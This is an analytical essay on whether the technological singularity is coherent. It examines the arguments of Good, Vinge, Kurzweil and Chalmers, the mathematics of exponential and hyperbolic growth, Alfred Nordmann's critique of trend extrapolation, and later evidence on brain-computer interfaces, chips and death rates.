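# Critiques of the technological singularity: is a single moment of rapid change a coherent idea?

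## The idea of a technological singularity and the case for a sharp break

The technological singularity is a supposed point or period at which technology, usually through machines more intelligent than humans, changes the world too fast for people to follow or foresee. The term came from a mathematician and the main argument from a statistician. A science-fiction writer combined them, and an inventor popularized the result. *The Singularity* (Zorpette, 2008) described a simple version of the idea for readers of the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. In this version, soon after engineers build the first computer with greater-than-human intelligence, these machines begin building smarter ones. Each generation then takes days or weeks instead of years or decades, and explosive economic growth follows.

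Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. Superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level machines to far more capable ones. Writers call it hard if it takes hours to months and soft if it takes years or decades.

Critics of the singularity attack different parts of the idea. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann argues that it rests on carelessly extending past trends into the future, as if their causes must persist. The roboticist Rodney Brooks expects a long, gradual period of change rather than an event. Other writers object that the word "singularity" combines several largely unrelated claims. To judge these criticisms, we need the strongest version of the idea, which is much more careful than the one in popular magazines.

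### From a conversation to a forecast

The word "singularity" entered discussions of technological change through *John von Neumann*, Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend, a mathematician who had also worked on early computing. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not go on as before.

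Ulam's account of the idea is that single sentence, which summarises a conversation between friends, so nobody can tell how much of the wording is von Neumann's. It contains no mention of intelligent machines and no date, and it describes only the appearance of approaching a singularity. In mathematics, an "essential singularity" is a point near which a function settles towards no value, not even infinity, but nothing in the obituary shows whether von Neumann meant the term that strictly. The sentence comes straight after his remark that people might one day lose their curiosity about science and turn to entirely different things, which suggests that he had culture in mind as much as machinery. Ulam added that von Neumann's forecasts were mostly right about the Second World War but wrong about the calamity he expected almost immediately after it.

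The British statistician I. J. Good brought machines into the idea with *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), an essay that later writers usually date to 1965. It opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good defined this as a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, and Good argued that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, and he thought it more probable than not that someone would build it within the twentieth century.

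Most of the essay's sections cover other subjects, such as how a machine might represent meaning or recall information, and the argument for the explosion takes a few lines. In that argument, the machine is the last necessary invention only if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that later quotations often omit.

Vernor Vinge, a novelist and computer scientist, attached the word "singularity" to Good's argument, first in a 1983 opinion piece for the magazine Omni and then in a paper for a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. In that paper, *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) noted that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind. For Vinge, the essence of the singularity was the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, without which the world would get only a glut of technical riches. He listed four routes to it: intelligent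 computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, interfaces so close that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent, and biological improvement of the brain. He based his forecast on the steady improvement of computer hardware. Because enthusiasts had been promising human-level machines "in thirty years" for thirty years, he gave specific dates, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

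Vinge differs from Good in emphasizing ignorance of what comes next. He described science-fiction writers who found an opaque wall across the future. They could once place the unknowable millions of years away, but now their most careful extrapolations reached it soon. Vinge's singularity is a prediction horizon, a date beyond which supposedly nothing useful can be foreseen, because the minds in charge by then would be better than those making the predictions. Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, told an audience of AI researchers that he still held to the same time window for the singularity, and that nobody had learned anything since 1993 about what life after it would be like.

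Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who had worked on machines that read printed text, based his case for the singularity on history and what he calls the law of accelerating returns. Kurzweil (2004), in *What's Your Law?*, described this law as feedback in which each stage of evolution produces more capable methods that are used to create the next stage, so each epoch moves faster than the one before. Evolution made humans, humans made technology, and humans now use technology to make better technology. He concluded that the rate of progress increases exponentially. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, complained that people misread the future because they expect it to resemble their present. He estimated that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000, which is the order of magnitude that results if the rate doubles every decade.

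Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which brought the idea to a wide public, divides all of history into six epochs. The first four are physics and chemistry, DNA, brains, and technology, and in the fifth, human technology merges with human intelligence. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) gives the two dates Kurzweil has repeated most often: 2029 for a machine that can do everything a human can, and 2045 for the singularity, when he expects people to have multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with what they have created. People are part of the process in Kurzweil's version, whereas it leaves them behind in Good's and they may not survive it in Vinge's.

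The twentieth century ended without the ultraintelligent machine that Good had expected. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted in 1996 that the singularity would come by 2021, but later withdrew both the date and the argument from hardware trends on which he had based it. Vinge's forecast runs until 2030 and Kurzweil's first date is 2029, so neither date has passed.

### The curves behind the words

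All these writers describe acceleration, and several call it exponential. But growth can accelerate along very different kinds of curve, and only one kind contains a singularity.

Money at compound interest grows exponentially, meaning that it grows in proportion to its own size. If a quantity x grows this way, so that dx/dt = kx, its doubling time is always ln 2 / k. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year passes a thousand after ten years, a million after twenty and a billion after thirty. It becomes enormous, but it is finite at every date. No year stands out, because someone looking back from year thirty sees the same shape as someone looking back from year ten. The "knee" at which the curve seems to shoot upward moves when the scale of the chart changes.

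If the quantity grows in proportion to its square, so that dx/dt = x², and starts at 1, its reciprocal shrinks by one per unit of time. So 1/x = 1 − t, and x = 1/(1 − t). The quantity reaches 2 at t = 1/2, 4 at t = 3/4 and 8 at t = 7/8. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into one unit of time, and at t = 1 the formula gives no finite value. This is called hyperbolic growth, and t = 1 is a singularity in the mathematical sense. Any exponent above 1 produces a singularity at some finite time, though an exponent of exactly 1 does not. With dx/dt = x^1.1, for example, it occurs at t = 10.

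The last curve is the S-curve, which bacteria in a dish follow. Growth is proportional to size at first and then slows as the quantity x nears a ceiling K, so that dx/dt = x(1 − x/K). With a starting value of 1 and a ceiling of 1,000, the three curves compare as follows.

| Time t | Exponential (dx/dt = x) | Hyperbolic (dx/dt = x²) | S-curve (ceiling 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 2 | 1.65 |
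| 0.9 | 2.46 | 10 | 2.46 |
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 100 | 2.69 |
| 1 | 2.72 | infinite | 2.71 |
| 5 | 148 | no value | 129 |
| 10 | 22,026 | no value | 957 |

Up to t = 1, the exponential and the S-curve differ by no more than a hundredth. Someone who had measured only that stretch could not tell which curve the data followed without knowing the ceiling from another source.

The case for expecting technology to follow the square is an argument about speed. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set it out in 1985, and Yudkowsky gave a shorter version in 1996. The philosopher David Chalmers, who retells both, calls it the speed explosion. If computing speed doubles for every two years of work by chip designers, growth is exponential while the designers are human. If the designers are instead programs running on the chips, they work twice as fast after the first doubling, so their next two years of work take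 one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months, the next takes three, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on adds up to four years. At each doubling the speed is exactly 4/(4 − t), with t in years, which is the hyperbola above on a longer timescale. The square appears because a faster chip both raises the speed that the designers are improving on and makes them work faster.

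Von Neumann's remark, taken literally, would require hyperbolic growth, but an "appearance" of approaching a singularity requires no particular curve. Good's conclusion that machines will leave human intelligence far behind needs only exponential growth, or an S-curve with a ceiling far above the human level. His word "explosion" also implies that the climb is short.

Kurzweil's law gives exponential growth, and an exponential has no singularity in 2045 or any other year. In the 2001 essay he argued that the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially. Such growth is much faster, but it too stays finite at every date. So 2045 can only mark a level on a smooth curve, the billionfold increase, and readers have only his word that this level counts as a rupture. A billionfold increase is about thirty doublings. Counting from 2029, his date for human-level machines, each doubling would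 take sixteen years divided by thirty, or a little over six months.

Vinge wrote in 1993 of an "exponential runaway", but later made clear that he did not mean an infinity. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, explained that he took the word "singularity" from mathematics, where it means a place where some regularity is lost, and from physics, where it means a place where the rules change and what lies beyond is harder to know. His argument requires exponential growth in hardware to last until it has produced a successor to human minds. After that a new rule applies, and he makes no claim about its formula.

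He also described how this might fail. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) said that exponential growth can collapse in a catastrophe, level off, or continue. A singularity is possible only if it continues. To explain how growth might level off, he proposed a half-joking law that the best possible software improves with the logarithm of hardware power. If that law holds and hardware power doubles every two years, software improves by the same fixed amount every two years. Large software projects would then fail, programs would grow larger for little gain, and hardware research would eventually stall because its tools weren't good enough. In his 1993 essay, he had expected the first signs of such a failure in the early 2000s, if it came at all.

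### Good's argument, premise by premise

Good's argument, made in a few lines, assumes that people will build a machine better than any human at every intellectual task. Designing machines is one such task, so this machine will be a better designer than the people who built it. Since it was the best they could produce, it can produce something better than itself. The same then holds for the machine it produces, and for each one after that.

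The reasoning fixes the direction of every step and leaves the size and the duration open. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt it so that one could see where those enter. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one beyond the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for superintelligence, a mind that stands to the cleverest human roughly as that human stands to a mouse. In slightly compressed form the argument runs:

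1. People will create AI before long, unless a defeater intervenes.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon, unless a defeater intervenes.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon, unless a defeater intervenes.
4. So, unless a defeater intervenes, superintelligence will exist before too long.

Chalmers's time limits are generous, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon" meaning within decades. In 2010 he wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, but he gave it a better than even chance before 2100. He thought the obstacle was finding the right algorithms, so hardware trends were a poor guide to when it would arrive.

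Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using a capacity they have to create other intelligent systems. Examples include a nuclear war, a ban on the research, and a lack of interest. A lack of the capacity itself does not count as a defeater, so if machines turn out to be unable to design much better machines, the argument fails. If the term covered anything that could prevent a singularity, the conclusion would be only that a singularity will happen unless something prevents it.

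Chalmers offers two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, and people will in time be able to emulate it, which means simulating its inner workings closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Such an emulation would be AI. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should manage it much faster. Neither argument depends on whether the machine would be conscious, because Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone.

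The second premise depends on how a human-level mind is made. Some methods cannot readily be improved to produce a more intelligent one. Biological reproduction is one example, since parents have no obvious way to do it better and produce geniuses. Brain emulation is another, because a more exact copy of an ordinary brain would be no more intelligent. But a program that is written, trained or bred by artificial evolution can nearly always be improved, and if AI is made in one of these ways, AI+ should soon follow. Anyone who rejects this has to believe that human intelligence is at or very near the limit of what is possible or what people can build. Chalmers sees no particular reason why evolution should have stopped there.

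The third premise is Good's intelligence explosion. The first AI+ exceeds its maker's intelligence by some margin δ. If every machine that exceeds its maker by δ can build another that exceeds it by δ, enough steps will add up to superintelligence. Chalmers supports this condition with what he calls the proportionality thesis, the assumption that a given increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

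Whether successive generations of machines reach superintelligence depends on how quickly the gains shrink, if they shrink at all. Suppose superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence, on some sensible scale. If each generation improves on the last by 10 per cent, the sequence gets there in 49 generations. But if a gain of 10 per cent yields only 5 per cent at the next generation, then 2.5, then 1.25, which is Chalmers's own illustration of diminishing returns, the sequence never gets there. The total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent, however many generations follow, even though every machine is still better than its maker, as Good's reasoning requires.

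Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion. He replies briefly that, among humans, modest differences in design ability, such as that between Alan Turing and an average person, seem to go with huge differences in what gets designed. A 10 per cent gain in ability might therefore bring breakthroughs worth more than 10 per cent. He adds that limited gains in intelligence, together with large gains in speed, would still produce some of the effects of an explosion.

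Some people doubt that intelligence is a single thing that can be measured on a scale. Chalmers has a version of the argument that does not assume it is. This version requires one capacity that can be used to improve itself, such as programming ability, where better programmers can write still better programmers. It also requires that other capacities improve along with that one. The first condition produces an explosion in the one capacity, and the second determines whether the explosion matters outside computing. Chalmers calls it a substantive open question how far skill at programming goes together with skill at science, war or making peace.

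### Why the break might take hours

Chalmers's premises don't require the change to be sudden. A chain of superior machines that took eighty years to unfold would satisfy them. *The Singularity: A Reply*, his answer to 26 commentaries on his paper, defines the singularity as a rapid increase in intelligence. But in the original paper, the proof for the third premise sets no date for superintelligence. Chalmers gets the "soon" from an extra premise, that the machines will run on hardware much faster than brains.

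*What about the Singularity?* (Kuipers, 2006) put numbers on that premise. Kuipers, himself an AI researcher, imagined that his laboratory finishes a human-level program at noon on a Friday and that everyone leaves to celebrate without turning off the computers. If the program thinks a million times as fast as a person, it has had over 8,200 years to itself by noon on Monday. It is faster than a person but no more intelligent. Kuipers guessed that it would have gone mad with boredom by then, and he was not very worried about the prospect. Good had earlier used the same factor of a million for the likely advantage of computers over the brain in the speed of single pulses, but he concluded that the machine would probably still have to do a very great many things in parallel to match a brain.

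Vinge made the fullest case for a hard takeoff, by which he meant a transition that takes perhaps less than 100 hours and has no obvious warning signs. A soft takeoff would take years, and people might argue about when it began and ended. He classed the scenario in Kurzweil's book as soft. Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge’s Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* quotes his description of a hard takeoff from a 2008 essay. A research group is working through variants of a general theory when one experiment finally succeeds, and the result transforms the world "in just a matter of hours".

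He gave two reasons. One was Slammer, a 2003 computer worm that spread across the internet in minutes. Earlier technical revolutions had to wait for factories, railways and schools to be built, but a program can spread through computers that are already installed and networked around the world.

Vinge also argued in 1993 from the rise of humans among the animals. Animals adapt too, but often no faster than natural selection, in which each variant is tested by whether it survives in the world. Humans can run such tests in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. To any other species, human history is an incomprehensible acceleration that began without warning. If people build something that can run these tests as much faster than humans as humans do than natural selection, they should expect to be in the position of the animals.

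Another remark in the 1993 essay supports the case better than the worm does. Vinge thought the software would be tricky and take many false starts, so thinking machines would probably arrive only after hardware had become much more powerful than a brain. If he was right, the first program that works will have spare computing power from its first day. Slow progress in software would therefore make the break sharper when it comes, even though it sounds like an argument against the singularity.

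These grounds show only that a hard takeoff is conceivable, and Vinge claimed little more in 2008, when he wrote that people "might" see such a runaway. The worm spread fast because it was tiny and only copied itself. The comparison with animals gives a ratio between two speeds but no duration. In 2010 Vinge proposed that a better precedent might be the Cambrian explosion, when a great variety of complex life appeared about half a billion years ago. That event took millions of years, and he thought the coming one could bring as much variety in decades, which would be a soft takeoff. He had never wished for a hard takeoff, which he compared to an avalanche or an earthquake, and which he could imagine as the side effect of an innocent experiment or the climax of an arms race.

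### The premises that carry the weight

A critic can accept that human-level machines are possible, and even that better ones would follow, and still deny that there will be a sharp break. Those two premises and the trends forecasters use matter for the predicted date, but whether there will be a break depends on other things.

Chalmers calls the first assumption, proportionality, the most crucial in the argument. He points out that for any measure of intelligence on which the argument works, there is almost certainly a rescaled one, perhaps logarithmic, on which it fails. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, for example, a quantity that grows tenfold with every generation rises by 1 each time, which is not an explosion. Defenders of the argument therefore need a measure that people would recognise as intelligence before any claim about its curve means much.

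The speed explosion argument assumes that each doubling takes half as long as the last. If every generation also needs a month for something that a faster mind cannot speed up, such as making new chips or waiting for an experiment, the intervals shrink towards a month and growth becomes exponential rather than hyperbolic. Doubling every month would still be extremely fast, but if the minimum were two years, growth would be no faster than the rate at which the argument starts. Chalmers concedes that most feedback loops in nature slow down for lack of energy or some other resource, though he expects the supply to last for many generations of machines. He also accepts that physics rules out a literal infinity, so growth must eventually slow even on the most favourable assumptions. His argument therefore depends on the limit being very high.

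The idea's own defenders disagree about defeaters. Chalmers thought the most likely ones were motivational, meaning that people, or the machines themselves, would choose not to go on. Vinge thought that choice would have almost no effect on the outcome. He argued that the military and commercial advantage of each advance is so great that a government that forbids it only ensures that someone else gets there first. Chalmers heard the same argument from cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, who did not expect the United States to prevent the creation of such machines, since that would only make a foreign power more likely to build them first.

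The most demanding condition for a takeoff in hours is that the decisive ability arrives more or less whole, in a single experiment, and in a world that has not already spent years adjusting to machines that are nearly as good. If the abilities instead arrive piecemeal, with machines becoming good at mathematics one year and passable at engineering three years later, there may be no single day on which a laboratory achieves the breakthrough.

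## Alfred Nordmann: the argument rests on extrapolation

In June 2008 the magazine IEEE Spectrum published a special report on the singularity. In the introduction, *Waiting for the Rapture*, Glenn Zorpette explains that the editors looked mostly for people who had neither publicly embraced nor rejected the idea, and that they gave Vinge the last word. Zorpette listed Alfred Nordmann, a professor of philosophy and the history of science at Darmstadt Technical University, alongside a nanotechnologist and a semiconductor researcher as writers who would explain where visions of the singularity were myopic. The magazine's announcement, which Nanowerk carried, summarized Nordmann's article in one line, saying that the argument for "technological fabulism" rests on baseless extrapolations.

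In *Singular Simplicity*, Nordmann (2008) denies that technological progress has accelerated and argues that, even if it had, a singularity would not follow. He also complains that experts take too much on trust and that visions of a singularity draw attention away from present problems, but his factual argument doesn't depend on either complaint.

Nordmann's opponents did hold the views he attacks. Vinge opened his 1993 essay by calling the acceleration of technology "the central feature of this century". According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, Kurzweil treats the exponential trend as proof that the singularity is inevitable and close.

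### Two lifetimes

Nordmann, born in 1956, thinks he has seen less technological progress than his parents did, let alone his grandparents. He grants that he lived through the information age, driven by a doubling of computing power every 18 to 24 months. He also counts the birth-control pill, which in his view changed the culture as profoundly but is not improving at an accelerating rate. He says little came of the moon landings, and biotechnology and nanotechnology had not yet affected his life at all.

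Nordmann's grandmother lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, through the introduction of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear power, plastics, the computer, most vaccines and all antibiotics. In 1924 she was among the first in her neighbourhood to own a car. He writes that child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 per cent over her lifetime.

This comparison is a poor measurement because it covers about eighty years for his grandmother and only fifty-two for Nordmann. He also chose the inventions, and readers who commented on the online version easily compiled rival lists, including one that runs from cash machines to satellite navigation. Another reader pointed out that nobody can yet know which recent inventions will matter. A third objected that sewers and clean water did more to keep children alive than most of the inventions his grandmother saw arrive.

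The comparison is still better evidence than it looks, because Kurzweil's claim is so large. His estimate for the twenty-first century amounts to a rate of progress that doubles every decade. If the grandmother lived from 1885 to 1965, then at that rate Nordmann had by 2008 lived through about nineteen times as much progress as she saw in her whole life. A gap that large should be obvious whichever changes are listed. Anyone who finds it hard to say which of the two lives saw more change has reason to doubt that progress as people experience it doubles every decade. This conclusion is weaker than Nordmann's claim that progress has slowed, which a family history cannot establish.

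Nordmann blames intelligent people's belief in acceleration on a chart of productivity since the dawn of humanity, on which the line rises very gently until about 1750 and then almost straight up. He attributes the steep part to capitalism, an economic system built on growth. He argues that new markets and a finer division of labour raise output, but that neither is the same as technological progress.

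Nordmann is right that output does not measure technology. But he does not try to estimate how much of the growth each cause produced, and division of labour alone could not have produced antibiotics or transistors, which had to be invented. Although the economist Robin Hanson argued in the same issue that a singularity may be near, he agrees with Nordmann about the recent past. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson (2008) found little sign of recent acceleration in world output between 1950 and 2003.

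### From chips to brains

Nordmann's second step concerns Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular interval. He accepts that the law has held so far and attributes this to the chip manufacturers, who adopted it as their road map and spent vast sums on research to keep up with it. The manufacturers never denied that the law would run into physical limits, and in 2008 many feared that it soon would. Nordmann complains that the singularity's advocates extend the law indefinitely, assume that nanotechnology will keep it going, and then apply the same curve to biotechnology and the study of the mind.

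In *Excerpts from The Spike*, the singularity advocate Damien Broderick responds to the objection about limits by describing a fast-moving technology as a stack of S-curves. When one component technology levels off, another takes over. A series of S-curves can add up to an exponential, but only if each successor is ready in time, and earlier successors do not guarantee another. In the same passage, Broderick reports that the number of internet nodes was growing by 30 per cent a month. At that rate, a thousand machines would become nearly seven billion within five years, more than the world's population at the time.

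The more serious objection is to applying the trend in chips to other fields. Extending a trend makes sense when someone knows what drives it and has reason to expect that cause to last. People knew what drove progress in chips because the industry had a plan and funded it, but no comparable plan governed research on the brain.

Nordmann's main example is the brain-computer interface, a device that lets a person control a computer with brain signals alone. In 2002, he writes, people could send 2 bits a minute. Four years later they could send 40 bits a minute, or five letters. If progress continued at this rate, the argument went, the link would be as fast as speech by 2020. He found a similar hope in a 2002 report from the US National Science Foundation and the Department of Commerce, that such links might replace spoken language where speed mattered.

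Five letters make roughly one English word, so Nordmann's 40 bits a minute come to one word a minute. People talk at about 150 words a minute, which on his count of eight bits to a letter is 6,000 bits. (Eight bits is what a computer commonly uses to store a letter, and a letter in running English carries much less information. Since the same factor applies to the start and to the target, the dates below do not change.)

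The predicted year depends on what "this rate" means. If the speed increases by 9.5 bits a minute every year, it reaches 173 bits a minute in 2020, a little over four words a minute, and matches speech some time in the 2630s. If it instead multiplies by twenty every four years, it passes 6,000 bits a minute before the end of 2012 and reaches 1.4 million by 2020, about 240 times the speed of speech.

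So neither reading gives 2020. To get from 40 bits in 2006 to 6,000 in 2020, the speed has to double about every 23 months, which is within the 18 to 24 months that Nordmann quotes for computing power. He does not show where the date came from, but it looks as if somebody applied the chip industry's growth rate to the latest figure for brain interfaces, which is the habit he objects to.

Nordmann rejected the forecast because the trend line leaves out a limit. Users had to concentrate hard to send each bit, which he thought was far more tedious than speaking. He argued that scientists would have to learn much more about how particular thoughts correspond to physical processes in the brain before they could make it easier.

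### What the implants achieved

Nothing had matched the speed of speech by 2020. That year, Francis Willett and colleagues released results from a paralysed man who imagined writing letters by hand, which Nature published in 2021. Electrodes in the part of his brain that controls movement recorded the activity this produced, and a program turned it into text at 90 characters, or about 18 words, a minute.

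Two groups then reported much faster systems in Nature in August 2023. Willett's group at Stanford worked with a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly because of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling muscles. As she tried to speak, the system produced 62 words a minute from a 125,000-word vocabulary, and 23.8 per cent of its output was wrong. Sean Metzger and colleagues in San Francisco reached 78 words a minute with a woman paralysed by a stroke. Their system had a vocabulary of only 1,024 words, and about a quarter of its output was wrong.

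| Year | Equal yearly steps | Doubling every 23 months | Twentyfold every four years | Speed reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2020 | 4 | 150 | 36,000 | 18 |
| 2023 | 5 | 440 | 340,000 | 62 and 78 |

*All speeds in words a minute, at 40 bits a word.*

Accuracy improved next. Nicholas Card and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, reported in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2024 that a man with ALS conversed at about 32 words a minute, using a system that had a vocabulary of 125,000 words and got 2.5 per cent of words wrong. In a 2025 preprint, the group reported that he had produced nearly two million words with the system at home, at an average of 56 a minute, which is more than a third of the speed of ordinary speech.

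The enthusiasts' date was wrong, and extending the 2002 to 2006 trend by equal ratios gives a result that is off by a factor of thousands. A forecast of only equal yearly steps would also have been wrong, by a factor of twelve or more in 2023. Between 2006 and 2023 the top speed doubled about every two years and nine months, but that figure rests on two endpoints and quite different methods, so extending it further would be rash.

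Nordmann was also partly wrong about what progress required. The researchers succeeded without a theory of how thoughts relate to brain processes. They recorded the commands that the brain sends to the mouth and throat, and trained a program on many examples to match those commands with speech sounds. A statistical language model then helped to guess the words. This avoids most of the tedium Nordmann described, because the user only has to try to talk. But it has not given anyone direct access to thought. In 2025 Erin Kunz and colleagues at Stanford reported in Cell that they could decode sentences people only imagined saying, but with a vocabulary of 125,000 words, even their best result had about a quarter of the words wrong.

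The method also has a speed limit, because a system that decodes attempts to speak cannot run much faster than its user could speak. The curve therefore has to flatten at around 150 words a minute. That would be an enormous gain for a paralysed person, but a healthy person can already do the same with a microphone. The 2002 report had hoped for a channel faster than the voice.

### Chips, blood tests and death rates

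Since 2008, transistor counts have grown more slowly than an indefinite extension of Moore's law requires, though faster than the industry feared at the time. Nvidia's largest graphics chip had 1.4 billion transistors in June 2008. The company's H100, from 2022, has 80 billion, about 57 times as many, whereas doubling every two years would have multiplied the count by 128. Some of the increase came from making the chip bigger. The number of transistors per square millimetre rose about fortyfold, doubling roughly every two years and seven months. Intel's chief executive told investors in 2015 that his company's doubling interval had lengthened to nearly two and a half years. Clock speeds, the number of steps a processor takes each second, had already stopped rising rapidly in the mid-2000s.

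So the limit has appeared as a gradual slowdown. In 2016 the semiconductor industry issued the last road map of the kind that Nordmann credited with sustaining Moore's law, and its successor no longer centred on regular doubling. This fits his explanation well, because the people who had kept the trend going decided that they could no longer do so at the old cost.

His second example of a borrowed curve was the "lab on a chip", a small device that makes many measurements on a single drop of blood. He complained that visionaries assumed a second Moore's law was about to transform medical diagnosis. Such a chip might produce huge amounts of data, he argued, but nobody could do much with it without great advances in other fields, such as pathology and physiology.

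The best-known attempt to sell the vision was Theranos, a Californian company that promised hundreds of tests from a few drops of blood. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2015 that the company's own device handled only a small fraction of the tests on offer. The company dissolved in 2018. Theranos is a poor test of Nordmann's point, because the device did not even produce the data. A British trial of screening for ovarian cancer is a better one. Usha Menon and colleagues followed more than 200,000 women, some of whom had a yearly blood test that a program interpreted. They reported in The Lancet in 2021 that the blood tests found more cancers at an early stage, but no fewer women died of the disease.

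Nordmann also mocked the expectation that doctors would routinely tell patients about coming diseases that had no cure. Blood tests for Alzheimer's disease partly meet that expectation. American regulators cleared one in 2025, but only for people who already show signs of the illness. The test came from decades of research on two proteins and did not depend on a doubling curve for blood chips.

Nordmann was wrong about death rates when he claimed that illness and death from cancer and stroke continued "practically unabated, even in developed countries". In the United States, the age-adjusted cancer death rate peaked in 1991 and had fallen by about a sixth by 2007 and about a third by 2022, according to the American Cancer Society. The rate for stroke fell by nearly 30 per cent between 1999 and 2007, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. His remark about stroke fits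 the years after the article much better, because the American rate has hardly improved since about 2013.

On a more generous reading, Nordmann meant the number of deaths, unadjusted for age. Annual cancer deaths in the United States rose from about 560,000 in 2007 to 608,000 in 2022 because the population grew and aged. Even on that reading, the example does not help him much. The age-adjusted death rate has fallen steadily by one or two per cent a year, which is real progress, but he needed only to point out that this is nothing like an exponential explosion.

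### What the defenders replied

Vinge answered Nordmann in the closing article of the special report. He agreed that anyone who uses trends to make outright forecasts risks embarrassment, but thought that two trends at least make a singularity possible. One is life's very long tendency towards greater complexity, which humans have continued by building tools that help them think. The other is the improvement of computer hardware, which he expected to continue for as long as people wanted better machines. He thought they would keep wanting them if programmers could put the extra power to use.

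Nordmann and Vinge disagree less than it seems. Both say Moore's law held because people kept paying for it, and Vinge had already described in 2005 how hardware might level off. If Vinge claims only that faster hardware makes superhuman machines possible, Nordmann has given no reason to deny it. But in the same article Vinge stood by his old statement that he would be surprised if the singularity had not happened by 2030. He still needed the hardware trend to support that date, because showing that such machines are possible doesn't show when they will arrive.

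In the special report, the science journalist John Horgan, himself a sceptic, put the brain at 10 quadrillion operations a second and wrote that supercomputers would pass that figure within a decade if current trends continued. Vinge recalled that the roboticist Hans Moravec had projected in 1988 that hardware fit for human-level performance would exist by 2010. Japan's K computer passed 10 quadrillion operations a second in 2011, well within Horgan's decade, but no human-level mind came with it. The hardware extrapolation was sound, but it did not answer the question about minds. Jim Fruchterman, an engineer who found the singularity plausible, told the magazine that futurists are much better at predicting simple measures such as Moore's law than changes in human society.

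The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, published a different reply on its website. *What Singularity?* concedes Nordmann's point about ordinary lives. The writer says a middle-class American family in the 1950s lived about as comfortably as one does today, and that standard was already good enough. He blames the slowdown since then on opposition. For everyone who works on a new technology, he says, somebody else now believes they are saving the planet by stopping it, and products that consumers can see are the easiest to attack. Meanwhile science and computing kept advancing, which left a store of unused knowledge. He argues that if some country recovered its old enthusiasm, huge advances could follow "almost overnight".

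This argument for a sudden jump does not depend on smooth curves, but the evidence for it is thin. The post lists three scientific achievements from the period that Nordmann found disappointing: the molecular mechanisms of life, a workable quantum electrodynamics (the theory of how light and matter interact) and a map of the human brain. Only the molecular biology is a fair example. Physicists had completed the essentials of quantum electrodynamics by about 1950, before Nordmann was born, and nobody has yet mapped the wiring of a whole human brain. Opposition may well explain nuclear power's troubles, but it does not explain why a cancer treatment takes so long, since hardly anyone objects to one.

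Foresight Institute's follow-up a day later, *ESP*, points out that Vinge's singularity was only ever about machine intelligence, so it does not matter whether anyone has a flying car or a cure for cancer. It adds that obstacles in other fields drive talented people into software, where they are free to tinker, and so bring thinking machines closer. If that is right, Nordmann's comparison of two lifetimes measures the wrong thing. Nordmann's own account allows for this, since computing is the one field he credits with steady doubling. But the change *ESP* describes is hardly a sharp break, because it expects machines to take over decisions piece by piece, starting with bank tellers and ending with bank presidents, with little difference at first.

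### Arguments that need no trend line

Hanson made the most telling objection in a comment beneath Nordmann's article. He agreed that it was reasonable to doubt that change had accelerated over the last century, and to doubt that Moore's law would hold forever or extend to other fields. But he denied that a singularity depends on either claim.

Hanson argues partly from history: growth jumped when people took up farming and again when they took up industry, so it may jump once more. This is also an extrapolation, from only two clear cases, and Nordmann could object to it even more strongly than to Moore's law. Hanson says it would be foolish to expect confidently that every pattern will continue, but also foolish to ignore the patterns.

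The stronger part of Hanson's case concerns labour. Wages take about two-thirds of income in rich countries, and trained people are slow to produce. If a machine could do most mental work as well as a person, owners could copy it as fast as they needed workers. Hanson estimates that this alone could double or quadruple the growth rate. He puts the present doubling time of the world economy at about 15 years, so it would fall to between four and eight. To reduce it to months, he adds that computing has long become cheaper much faster than the economy has grown, and that its cost would fall even faster as more people used and studied computers. This step relies on Moore's law again. Without it, he can still argue for much faster growth, but most people would see a doubling time of several years as a very long boom.

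Good's argument for an intelligence explosion depends even less on the past, since it would be the same if technology had stood still for a century. Vinge's case for a hard takeoff, in the passage that Gizmodo quoted, likewise starts from a computer worm and the rise of humans among the animals. Nothing in Nordmann's article bears on these arguments. He mentions near the beginning that machines are supposed to become conscious and then perfect themselves, refers readers to other articles in the issue, and never returns to the subject. Several readers noticed this, and one asked what would follow if Moore's law reached a physical limit only after making a self-improving machine possible.

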